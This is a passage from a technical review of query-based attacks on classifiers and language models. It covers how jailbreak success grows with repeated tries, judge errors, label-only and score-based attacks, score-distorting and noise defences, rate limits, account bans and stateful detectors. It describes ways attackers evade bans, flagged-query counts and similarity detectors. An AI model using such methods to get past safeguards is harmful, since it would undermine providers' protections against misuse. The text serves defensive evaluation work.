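−ln(success rate) = k · N^(−c)

for constants k and c that depend on the model. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, so the failure rate falls by the same factor each time N doubles. They fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks. For models where the final success rate was high, the predictions were consistently too low.

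The power-law fit seems odd, because repeated tries at one request should make its chance of survival fall exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain it using the same data. Each request did follow an exponential, but at very different rates, and the average of such curves can be a power law. They prove that a power law with exponent c appears if the density of hit rates p near zero is proportional to p^(c−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. A Beta distribution has this property, with c equal to its parameter a. One model, Llama 3 8B, broke on every request within the budget. It had no group of requests with extremely low hit rates, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

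At large query budgets, success depends on how many requests have a very low chance of working on any single try. A power law fitted to the two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies that an attacker would need about a billion tries per request to reach a 99% success rate. If very low chances are rarer than the power law assumes, the attacker would need far fewer tries.

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta model's forecasts using three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 100 tries at each of 159 requests, fitted a and b, and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed hit rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it treated every request that failed all 100 tries as one that would never succeed. In one case, the simpler method predicted 77%, the Beta model predicted 89%,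 and the measured rate was 93%.

In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli disputes the power law, based on experiments on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and up to 400 harmful requests. The exponent, which a power law holds fixed, rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Ten times as many tries remove about a fifth of the remaining failures when the exponent is 0.1, and 99% when it is 2. Biroli explains the rise with a model in which the logarithms of the hit rates roughly follow a bell curve, which makes very low hit rates rarer than under a Beta distribution.

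Biroli fitted this model to results with up to 100 variants of each request and predicted what share of requests would survive 10,000 variants. The predictions for two Qwen models were off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model's predictions were off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and almost 2 for the larger one.

Biroli's forecast covers more variants than the fit but fewer queries, so it is less useful for saving queries than it sounds. The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 answers per request, while the test used one answer to each of 10,000 variants. Most of the experiments also varied the requests in a way that requires white-box access, although a check with black-box variations gave the same overall pattern.

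The two models' predictions differ mainly for the last few requests to break. On the smaller Qwen model, the predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, by which point fewer than one request in a thousand should have remained unbroken. The Beta model may be good enough for a provider who wants the success rate to within a few percentage points. It is less reliable for predicting when the hardest requests will break, and a small test set contains too few of them to determine this. With 400 requests, the end of the curve depends on a handful of them, and once only the hardest is left, the failure rate falls exponentially regardless of the overall distribution.

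### No successes in N tries

If every try at a request fails, the hit rate may be zero or just low. A hit rate of p gives a 95% chance of at least one success within about 3/p independent tries, so after N failures and no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that the hit rate is below about 3/N. This bound is 3% for 100 tries and 0.03% for 10,000.

This is weaker than it may seem, because an attacker can have as large a budget as the tester. If the hit rate is 3/N, another N tries have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with Q queries succeeds at most 5% of the time, the tester needs about 58Q tries without a success. For a budget of 10,000 queries, that is about 580,000 tries at a single request.

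Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit in July 2026. They tested an attack on three open models with a published defence, making 100 tries at each of 100 requests. The attack broke 67, 22 and 15 of the requests on the three models. To extrapolate to larger budgets, they used the Beta model, but because many requests never broke, they had to add a separate group with a hit rate of exactly zero. The fit was poor. It predicted 55%, 19% and 9% for 100 tries, well below the measured rates, and even its forecasts for 1,000 tries were slightly lower than the measured results at 100. They drew no conclusion about larger budgets.

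The added group is therefore not evidence that any request is unbreakable. A request with a hit rate of 0.1% stays unbroken after 100 tries about 90% of the time, so it is hard to tell apart in the data from one with a hit rate of zero. Biroli handles the same problem by recording only that an unbroken request's hit rate was too low to measure.

Pooling the results of many requests gives a tighter bound, but only on their average hit rate. On two of the defended models, another attack that Zhang and colleagues tried got no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, 100 for each of 100 requests. The average hit rate is then below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Any single request could still have a hit rate near 3%, because it was tried only 100 times.

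The bound also requires the tries to be independent. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of one experiment, both the prompt and the model's random choices were fixed, so a hundred tries were the same try repeated. They reran the experiments with randomness switched on and recommend checking how many answers are distinct.

Developers can measure low hit rates more efficiently than attackers can, because they have access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the modified version's, so an answer that the modified version gives a thousand times as often counts as a thousandth of a success. They estimated hit rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers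 without a success would show only that the hit rate is below about 0.6%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) used the model's own probabilities to forecast failures over many different queries. A harmful answer that never appears in a test still has some probability, which a developer can often compute directly. They took the ten highest such probabilities in a test set and extrapolated from them to estimate the highest in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is precise enough to warn a developer that a model that passed a test may still fail over more queries, but not to certify that it is safe under a particular query budget.

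### Mistakes by the judge also accumulate

Nobody can read millions of answers, so researchers rely on automated judges, and each additional try gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 as harmful. After 10,000 tries at each request, the test will count about 63% of the requests as successful attacks.

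In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without a jailbreak. With a single answer per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three automated judges. With 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. One of the researchers read through answers and estimated roughly 42%, using informal criteria.

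Biroli had people check a sample of answers from one model and found that only 14% of those flagged by his main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Under the stricter judge's labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never got a harmful answer. His method still predicted the shape of the curve under both judges, but the absolute success rates depended heavily on the judge.

### Reporting a result at a fixed budget

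Suppose a developer tests 200 harmful requests with up to 1,000 queries each, and the attack succeeds on 12 of them. The developer should report a success rate of 6% within 1,000 queries per request, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10% if the 200 are a random sample of the requests that matter. The report should also give the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 queries, since an attacker may have a smaller budget than the tester.

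The other 188 requests were unbroken after 1,000 queries each, which doesn't show that they are safe. If the queries were independent, the 95% upper bound on any one request's hit rate is about 0.3% per query. The bound doesn't hold for all 188 at once, because about one in twenty requests with hit rates near 0.3% would survive 1,000 queries by chance.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating what counts as a success, when the attack stops, what access the attacker has and which other models or tools the attack uses. They also recommend checking the judge against human labels and running the unaltered requests with the same number of tries as the attack. Their own results show why the budgets need to match. On one model, under the original settings, the first of two attacks had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. When they limited both to five answers per request, the first had a success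 rate of 16% and the second 66%, though the limit also changed how the first attack searched.

A report should also name the attack, because the success rate and the 3/N bound apply only to the search the tester ran.

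## Restricting what each answer reveals

A provider can't choose which search an attacker runs, but it can choose how much each answer gives away. The main options, from the most revealing to the least, are:

- scores for every label
- scores for the top few labels, or only for the top one
- the top label without a score
- whether the service blocked the input
- no usable answer, because the service hides its verdict or delivers it too late

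An attacker can always ignore part of a more revealing answer, so moving down the list to less revealing answers never makes a model easier to attack, though it may not make it much harder.

### What attackers lose without scores

Ilyas and colleagues measured this in 2018 by attacking Inception v3 when it returned three different kinds of output. The attack had to make the network give a wrong label chosen in advance, with a perturbation limit of 0.05.

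| Attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

If a service shows only the top label and its score, an attacker who starts from the original photograph can't see the score of the chosen wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph that really had that label and worked back toward the original, as label-only attacks do. They used the same method on Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some labels, and got it to label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a perturbation limit of 0.1.

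The label-only attack made up for the missing score by sending 50 slightly different copies of each image and counting how many kept the chosen label. Using 50 queries in place of one explains nearly all of the 54-fold increase from the middle row of the table to the last. The 2.7 million queries are therefore mostly a result of this method and are weak evidence of how many a better one would need.

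Later label-only attacks needed far fewer queries. The attack in *RayS* (2020) made ResNet-50 give a wrong label to 99.8% of photographs within 10,000 queries, again with a limit of 0.05. It needed a median of 296 queries, compared with 11 for Square Attack, which uses the scores. By 2026, Liu and colleagues' label-only attack needed at most 50 queries for more than half of its photographs. On ResNet-50, a typical attack now seems to need less than five times as many queries when the scores are hidden.

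Access to a score doesn't always help known attacks. Suya and colleagues compared attacks that had to produce a chosen label within 100,000 queries. A label-only attack mostly did better than two attacks that also used the top label's score. Hiding that score would not have made a service safer against these attacks.

### Fewer possible answers

The decision-tree bound for yes-or-no answers extends easily to answers with m possible values. Each query in the attacker's plan then has m branches, so a plan with q queries has at most m^q endpoints. If the best fixed rule defeats a share s of the possible models and the attacker may fail with probability κ, the attacker needs at least

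log₂((1 − κ)/s) / log₂(m)

queries. Because of the logarithm, reducing the number of possible answers raises this minimum only modestly. Going from 1,000 possible labels to a plain yes or no multiplies it by about ten.

The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on which yes-or-no question the service answers. The table compares three versions of the classifier with the secret pattern, which gives a wrong label when 64 values in the image match a hidden string of odds and evens.

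| Each answer reveals | Possible answers | Minimum from the bound | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of the 64 values match | 65 | 11 | 65 |
| Whether at least half match | 2 | 63 | About 70 |
| Whether all match | 2 | 63 | About 1.8 × 10^19 |

If the service reveals whether at least half of the values match, the attacker can start with any guess and its opposite. Unless both match on exactly half, one gets a "yes" and the other a "no". The attacker repeatedly halves the number of values on which the two guesses differ, until changing a single value changes the answer. The guess that gets a "yes" now has exactly 32 matches. Changing any one of its values turns the answer to "no" if that value matched and leaves it at "yes" if it didn't, so each further query reveals one value. Label-only attacks on images use the decision boundary in much the same way.

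If the service reveals only whether all 64 values match, there are still two possible answers, but nearly every answer is "no". An answer that is "yes" with probability p carries on average

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit when p is a half, 0.011 bits when p is one in a thousand, and about 3.5 × 10^-18 bits for a guess at the whole pattern. A filter that only reports whether it blocked an input can resemble either of the last two versions. It gives away a lot if small changes to the input often tip its decision, and very little if it blocks practically everything the attacker tries.

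Counting possible answers gives no useful bound for chatbots. A reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has up to 10^1000 possible values, so the lower bound on the queries needed to find the secret pattern would fall to one.

### Bits per query in language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attack needs depends on what a language model reveals. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, with up to 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks tried to jailbreak the models, extract their hidden instructions, or recover text the models had been trained to forget. An attack took about a thousand queries when the model returned only its answer, about a hundred when it also returned logits (the raw scores behind its choice of words), and a few dozen when it showed its full reasoning.

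The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin write that showing both logits and reasoning reduces queries about tenfold, which is less than the fall from a thousand to a few dozen. They also write that the median for jailbreaks fell from "thousands" of queries to tens, although they stopped every attack at 2,000. The logits made no difference to attacks that didn't adapt to the model's answers, because those attacks never used them.

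Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem that is meant to hold for every possible attack. If ε is the allowed probability of error and I is the most information, in bits, that one answer can carry about the attacker's target, it says that the attacker needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. This is wrong. Suppose the target is a yes-or-no fact, equally likely to be either, and the model answers truthfully. Then I is one bit and a single query settles the matter with no chance of error. For an error of at most one in a thousand, the formula demands ten queries.

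The proof correctly shows that the attacker must collect at least as much information as the initial uncertainty about the target minus the uncertainty the allowed error leaves. It then concludes that the attacker must collect at least log₂(1/ε) bits because the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), but this doesn't follow. The version Kaneko and Baldwin presented at NeurIPS contains the same step.

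The formula also fails for noisy answers, although the number of queries then grows with log(1/ε). If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote over nine queries has an error rate just under one in a thousand, but the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries.

Their paper also contains a sound bound, based on a standard result called Fano's inequality. If the target is equally likely to be any of K possibilities and no answer carries more than I bits about it, the attacker needs at least

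((1 − ε) log₂(K) − 1) / I

queries. For the secret pattern, K is 2^64. With an allowed error of 1%, the bound is 63 queries if each answer carries one bit. If the service reveals only whether all 64 values match, the bound rises to about 1.8 × 10^19, close to the true number. Fano's inequality does better here than the decision tree because it takes into account how predictable the answers are.

For jailbreaks, however, the sound bound is uninformative. Kaneko and Baldwin define the target as whether the model's reply is harmful, so K is 2 and the bound is negative. This target is also a poor fit for a jailbreaker's goal, because an attacker who correctly predicts that a model will refuse has learned the target but still has no jailbreak.

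Their measurements don't depend on the theorem. For attacks that adapted to the answers, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information per query. Part of this relationship may arise because some targets are easier than others. If one try in 1,000 succeeds, an answer can reveal at most 0.011 bits about whether a try succeeded. If one in 100 succeeds, the limit is 0.081 bits. Easier targets would therefore tend to need fewer queries and yield more information per query, even if the extra output gave the attacker no guidance.

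### Scores that mislead the attacker

A provider can also keep showing scores but alter them. The simplest way is to round them, but an attacker who changes many pixel values at once can often still see a difference in the scores. More elaborate defences keep the top label but distort the gap between its score and the runner-up's, which a score-based attacker tries to close.

An early defence of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), divides the range of possible gaps into intervals. In its simplest version, the reported gap shrinks within each interval as the true gap grows, so an attacker who follows the reports moves in the wrong direction. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) got around this by having the attacker reverse direction whenever progress stalled. The tests used Square Attack with 2,500 queries per photograph and a perturbation limit of 0.05. On the network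 RegNet-Y, accuracy with AAA fell from 79.9% under the ordinary attack to 17.5% when the attacker could reverse. With a wavy version of AAA designed to resist reversal, it fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Fu and colleagues' own defence cuts each interval into many short pieces. As the true gap rises, the reported gap alternates between rising on one piece and falling on the next. With their settings, the defence reports a true gap of 5.85 as about 5.90, but a true gap of 5.95 as 0.015. To an attacker, the tiny reported gap looks like near success, and any real progress within the interval then looks like a setback. Reversing direction doesn't help much, because the attacker can't tell which kind of piece an answer came from.

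They tested the defence against four versions of Square Attack. The table shows the share of photographs that each network still labelled correctly, out of 1,000 it had labelled correctly before the attack.

| Network | No defence, ordinary attack | Defended, ordinary attack | Defended, most effective of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
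| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The most effective version sometimes accepted changes that seemed to make the attack worse. It left accuracy at 58.1% on an undefended WideResNet-50, so it is a poor attack in general, and the defence barely affects it. The defence seems to force attackers into a search that makes little use of the scores. But Fu and colleagues chose all four versions themselves, and someone trying to break the defence might find a better one.

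They also prove that an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements will almost never succeed against a randomised form of the defence, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that the true gap starts at least as wide as an interval and that each step changes the scores only slightly. In the experiment on WideResNet-50, this attacker succeeded on about 30% of photographs within 2,500 queries, so the assumptions must have failed for many of those photographs.

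In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) tailor the distortion to each input. Their defence computes how the network's scores respond to changes in the image, then returns altered probabilities meant to make the slope the attacker measures point away from the true one. They allowed 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% when the change to each pixel value was limited, and from 87.8% to 4.2% when the straight-line distance from the original image was limited. On ImageNet, the success rate against a vision transformer fell from 97.9% to 33.8% under the per-pixel limit.

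### Averaging out random noise

Other defences add random noise to the image before classifying it, or to the scores afterwards. An attacker can send the same query several times and average the answers. If the noise in each score is independent with standard deviation σ, the average of k answers has standard deviation σ/√k.

Suppose a change to the image lowers the true confidence by 0.02, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the attacker averages 200 answers before the change and 200 after it, the standard deviation of the measured difference is 0.01. The attacker then gets the direction of the change right about 98% of the time. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries needed for the same reliability. Noise can therefore push an attack over a fixed budget, but an attacker with enough queries can always average it out.

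Attackers rarely need to be this certain at every step, because an occasional wrong move does little harm. In Javeri and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, adding noise to the scores reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries only from 99.5% to 83.5%, and adding noise to the image gave a nearly identical result. Fu and colleagues found image noise more effective on WideResNet-50, where 46.4% of photographs survived 2,500 queries.

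When the service adds noise to the image, averaging its answers gives the model's average score over many noisy versions of the image, rather than its score without noise. This average is still useful to the attacker because the service will also add noise to the finished adversarial example.

A provider could make exact repeats useless by computing the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same answer. But the attacker could then change one pixel value by 1/255 each time, which produces fresh noise and hardly affects the true score.

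Averaging repeated answers can't remove a fixed distortion. The defence from Javeri and colleagues always gives the same answer to the same query, so an attacker who repeats each query ten times wastes nine of them. When they tested this repeated-query attack on the vision transformer, it succeeded on 24.0% of photographs. An attack that reversed direction when it got stuck succeeded on 30.1%. Both rates were lower than the 33.8% they reported for the unmodified Square Attack, so these tests are weak evidence of what an attack designed specifically for this defence could achieve.

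### The label limits the protection

Distorting the scores can't protect a model better than hiding them completely, because the attacker can ignore them and use the label. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks. The same must be true of Javeri and colleagues' defence, which also leaves the top label unchanged.

On ResNet-50, with changes limited to 0.05 per pixel value, Javeri and colleagues cut the success rates of two score-based attacks to 35.7% and 20.2% within 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack succeeded on 92% of photographs within 500 queries, against the same type of network and under the same limit. The distortion is therefore little obstacle to an attacker who knows about label-only attacks.

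Even without such a defence, a network's scores sometimes mislead an attacker more than its labels do. *RayS* includes tests on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. The network's accuracy was 75.6% under a white-box attack that used gradients and 69.0% under the score-based Square Attack, but only 46.9% under the label-only attack with up to 40,000 queries.

To do better, a provider has to change the labels or the model. Adversarial training changes the model. On a standard adversarially trained network, the label-only attack reduced accuracy to 54.0%, close to the 51.1% under the white-box attack.

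### Delayed and hidden verdicts

A service might not need to answer immediately. For example, a platform could review uploads in batches and announce its decisions once a day. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each step of their attack with full scores, so the median of 11,550 queries is 231 steps. With one set of answers a day, such an attack would take 231 days.

Attackers can shorten the wait by sending more queries at once. With batches as large as Uesato and colleagues used, many attacks would finish in less than ten days, though each could take up to about 74,000 queries. A delay limits how often an attacker can adjust the attack, so it works best together with a daily query limit.

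Practice queries don't help an attacker who never learns the model's verdict. Every query in the decision tree then has only one branch, so the attacker ends up with the same rule whatever the model does. However many queries the attacker sends, the chance of success is at most s, the share of possible models that the best fixed rule defeats. Suya and colleagues give the example of an attacker who writes malware for a scanner that only the victim can run.

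But an attacker who can make many real attempts doesn't need to know which one worked. Suppose someone sends different malware to each of 3,000 victims, and each file has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the scanner. The chance that at least one gets through is 95%. Hiding the scanner's verdicts prevents the attacker from learning from failures, but it doesn't lower the chance that one of many random tries succeeds.

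Many services can't hide their verdicts. A spammer can send test messages to their own account and see which arrive, and a chatbot has to show its reply. A chatbot could give plausible but useless instructions when a message looks like an attack, and an attacker without expertise might not notice. But an honest user whose message looks like an attack would get the same false information.

### What honest users lose

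Most users lose very little when a service returns only the top few scores. Google's image service has tens of thousands of possible labels, and Suya and colleagues doubt that a full list of scores would help ordinary users.

Removing the scores altogether hurts users more, because they can no longer tell a confident answer from a guess. A hospital can't have doctors check every scan with a confidence below 90% if the software returns only "healthy" or "tumour". Hiding a language model's logits removes a similar measure of confidence, and hiding its reasoning makes mistakes in that reasoning harder to spot.

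Distorted scores may be worse than none, since they still look like confidences. If only two labels are plausible, gaps of 5.85 and 5.95 both mean the model is 99.7% confident. Fu and colleagues' defence would report 99.7% for one and 50.4% for the other, so the hospital would send the wrong scans to its doctors. Javeri and colleagues' defence changes the reported probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, and makes each answer take about 15% longer.

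Noise in the image can also change the label. At the two noise levels Fu and colleagues tested, WideResNet-50 mislabelled 2.6% and 4.2% of the photographs it had previously labelled correctly, even without an attacker.

If a filter blocks a harmless request without giving a reason, the user has to guess what to change and may end up sending repeated variations, as an attacker would. If the filter also hides the block, the user may never find out that the message didn't arrive, and so be unable to appeal.

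## Rate limits, bans, detection and attacks prepared elsewhere

Besides making each answer less useful, a provider can restrict how many answers an attacker gets. It can limit an account's daily or total queries, charge for each query, or ban the account after flagging a certain number of its queries as harmful. These limits differ mainly in what happens when the attacker opens more accounts.

Suppose an attack needs 100,000 queries and the service flags half of them.

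| Limit per account | Attacker with 1 account | Attacker with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries a day | Finishes in 100 days | Finishes in 1 day |
| 1,000 queries in total | Stops after 1% of the attack | Finishes |
| $1.50 per 1,000 queries | Pays $150 | Pays $150 |
| Ban at the tenth flagged query | Stops after about 20 queries | Stops after about 2,000 queries |

A daily limit by itself only delays the attack. A total cap or a ban can stop it only if the attacker can't get enough accounts. An attacker can't avoid a per-query price by opening more accounts, but honest customers have to pay it too. To make this attack cost $10,000, the provider would have to charge everyone ten cents a query, about 67 times the price in the table.

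### What it costs to replace banned accounts

An attacker can take what they have learned from one account to the next, so a ban costs them only the account. Suppose the attack needs Q queries, F of them flagged, and the provider bans each account at its k-th flagged query. The attacker then needs about F/k accounts. If an account costs a dollars and a query costs c dollars, the whole attack costs about

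aF/k + cQ.

Each flagged query therefore costs a/k dollars on top of its ordinary price. If each account is also limited to r queries a day and the attacker wants to finish within T days, they need at least Q/(rT) accounts. They have to buy either that many or the number needed to replace banned accounts, whichever is larger.

In the example, F is 50,000 and k is 10, so the attacker needs 5,000 accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) gives a rough idea of what the accounts might cost. It reports average prices for passing platforms' text-message check at registration, based on a year of data from sellers of fake verifications.

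| Price per account | Cost of 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|
| $0.10 (phone check, UK) | $500 |
| $0.26 (phone check, US) | $1,300 |
| $4.93 (phone check, Japan) | $24,650 |
| $100 (hypothetical stricter check) | $500,000 |

An attacker will buy phone numbers from the cheapest country the service accepts, so high prices in Japan don't protect a service that also accepts British numbers. The cost can be higher than the listed price because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. The prices cover only the phone check, and a service can also ask for a payment card or an identity document.

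Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data for their own models from its model Claude. They collected over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. An attack of 100,000 queries spread over that many accounts would need only about four from each, though these companies were not looking for adversarial examples. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, and one network reselling access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

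Bans hinder an attacker more if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. Anthropic noticed that some of the accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. If 100 accounts use the same payment card, a ban on one can lead to a ban on all of them.

### How many flags to allow

For an attacker who makes random tries, such as repeated requests to a chatbot, it matters how often the service flags a failure. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, draws a flag with probability f, and otherwise has no effect. Among the tries that end in either a success or a flag, a share f/(p + f) are flags. An account fails only if it collects k flags before its first success, so its chance of success is

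1 − (f/(p + f))^k.

Strict bans are of little use if the service misses most attempts. With a hit rate of 0.1% per try and a ban at the tenth flag, an account's chance of succeeding before it is banned is about 2% if the service flags half of all tries and 61% if it flags one in a hundred. On average, the attacker needs about 50 accounts in the first case and fewer than two in the second.

Banning accounts after fewer flags (a lower k) makes attacks more expensive, but it also gets more honest users banned. Suppose the service wrongly flags one harmless query in a thousand. If it banned accounts at the first flag, about 63% of customers who sent a thousand harmless queries would lose their accounts. If it banned them at the seventh flag, only about one in 12,000 would. But by 10,000 queries, 87% of honest customers would have reached seven flags, so the provider has to let old flags expire.

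If flags expire, the ban works like a rate limit. With a one-month expiry, for example, an attacker can collect six flags, wait for them to expire, and repeat this indefinitely on the same account.

### Attacks that avoid flagged queries

If flagged queries hurt the attacker more than others, the attack with the fewest queries isn't always the best. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, counted flagged and unflagged queries in label-only attacks on ResNet-50. They treated a query as flagged if it still got the original label, much as a filter for nude images would flag a picture it still recognised as nude. The last column below assumes the attacker has to change accounts after seven flags.

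| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 549 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 137 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 35 |

(RayS had a limit on the change to each pixel value, and the other two had a limit on straight-line distance.)

The attacks produce so many flagged queries partly because they use binary search to find the boundary between an accepted image and a flagged one, and about half of the midpoints they test are flagged. If the path between the images has 10,000 steps, a binary search takes about 14 queries, seven of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the accepted image takes about 5,000 queries on average, but only the last one is flagged. As a compromise, an attacker can move in steps of 100 until the first flag, then return to the last accepted point and move one step at a time. This takes at most about 200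 queries, two of them flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea against a commercial detector of sexual images. Standard RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a typical change of 32/255 per pixel value. Their version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. Meta's rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so they estimate that an attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. Cambridge reports an average price of $0.08 for verifying a Meta account, so using 13 fewer accounts would save about a dollar. At $100 per account, it would save $1,300.

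Avoiding flags can also take too many unflagged queries. The version of HopSkipJump with the fewest flags needed about 610 flagged queries instead of 953, but its unflagged queries rose from about 800 to more than a million. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that this can use up more accounts than it saves. The social network X allowed 2,400 posts a day, so sending a million images in one day would take over 400 accounts. If each account were banned at its tenth flag, the 610 flagged queries would use up only 61 accounts.

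Their own method accounts for both flagged and unflagged queries. If a flagged query counts c times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker divides each search interval in the ratio 1 to c, testing a point closer to the accepted image. When c is 1, this is ordinary binary search. When c is 1,000, binary search's weighted query total is about 2.5 times as large as this method's. The attacker also uses small random changes to estimate a direction, and shifts them towards the accepted side so that fewer are flagged.

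Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% in some settings, which mostly means that the adversarial example ended up closer to the original image for the same total budget. When each flagged query counted as 100 or 1,000 unflagged ones, the change to the direction estimates alone brought the example about 40% closer. The gains were small when a flagged query counted as only two or five. The higher ratios may be more realistic for social networks, since Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from published platform rules that a flagged query uses as much of an attacker's budget as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones.

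Score-based attacks usually start from the original image, so nearly every query before the first success gets a flag. They can still succeed with few flags. Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 would mean about ten flags, which would require two accounts at seven flags per account.

### Looking for similar queries

Stateful detection can flag harmless-looking queries that a filter judging each image separately would miss, because it checks whether they resemble earlier queries too closely. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They trained a network to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. Their detector compares each query with the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and raises an alarm if the average difference is too small. They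 set the threshold so that one ordinary image in a thousand would set off the alarm.

The provider closes an account at each alarm, so the number of alarms is the number of accounts an attacker needs for one adversarial example.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
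| NES, adapted to the detector | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The unmodified attacks set off an alarm about once every 51 queries, which is as fast as the detector can react because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The adapted attack made its queries look less alike and lasted about 138 queries per account.

An attacker with one account could also wait for the detector to discard earlier queries. Chen and colleagues estimate that the adapted attack would take more than a year if the detector stores queries for 100 hours. But an attacker who can buy accounts doesn't have to wait, and at the US price for a phone check, 97 accounts cost about $25.

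*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing each query with recent queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values, computes a short code for each of many overlapping stretches of the image, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. A small change to the image leaves most of these codes the same. If more than 25 match the fingerprint of an earlier query, the system rejects the new one. Changing accounts doesn't help the attacker, and an honest user who triggers the system by mistake loses only the answer to that query.

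The detector Blacklight caught all five attacks tested on four image-recognition tasks. It needed an average of seven queries or fewer to detect each attack except Boundary Attack, which took 19 to 48. When it rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the per-account detector from Chen and colleagues, attackers who continued under new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

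These results didn't hold up against attackers who adapted to the defence. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers can learn something from a rejection about which queries the system considers similar. They adapted six known attacks to use this information and tested them on four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the per-account detector. Against the strongest defences, success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100%, within query budgets that Feng and colleagues consider practical. More recently, Liu and colleagues reported that a randomised version of their label-only attack also evades Blacklight, which detected 95% to 100% of the competing attacks they tried.

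High detection rates against unmodified attacks are therefore weak evidence that a stateful defence works. A stricter threshold might catch more adapted attacks, but some honest users also send near-copies of earlier queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which can look almost identical for hours.

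*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on language models in which judging groups of similar queries together cut the success rates of two unmodified attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. However, adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

### When an attacker needs many harmful answers

A provider doesn't have to prevent every jailbreak if one harmful answer does little damage. A non-expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would probably need many answers, perhaps hundreds. Identity checks, monitoring and bans might then be enough to limit misuse, even if the model were easy to jailbreak.

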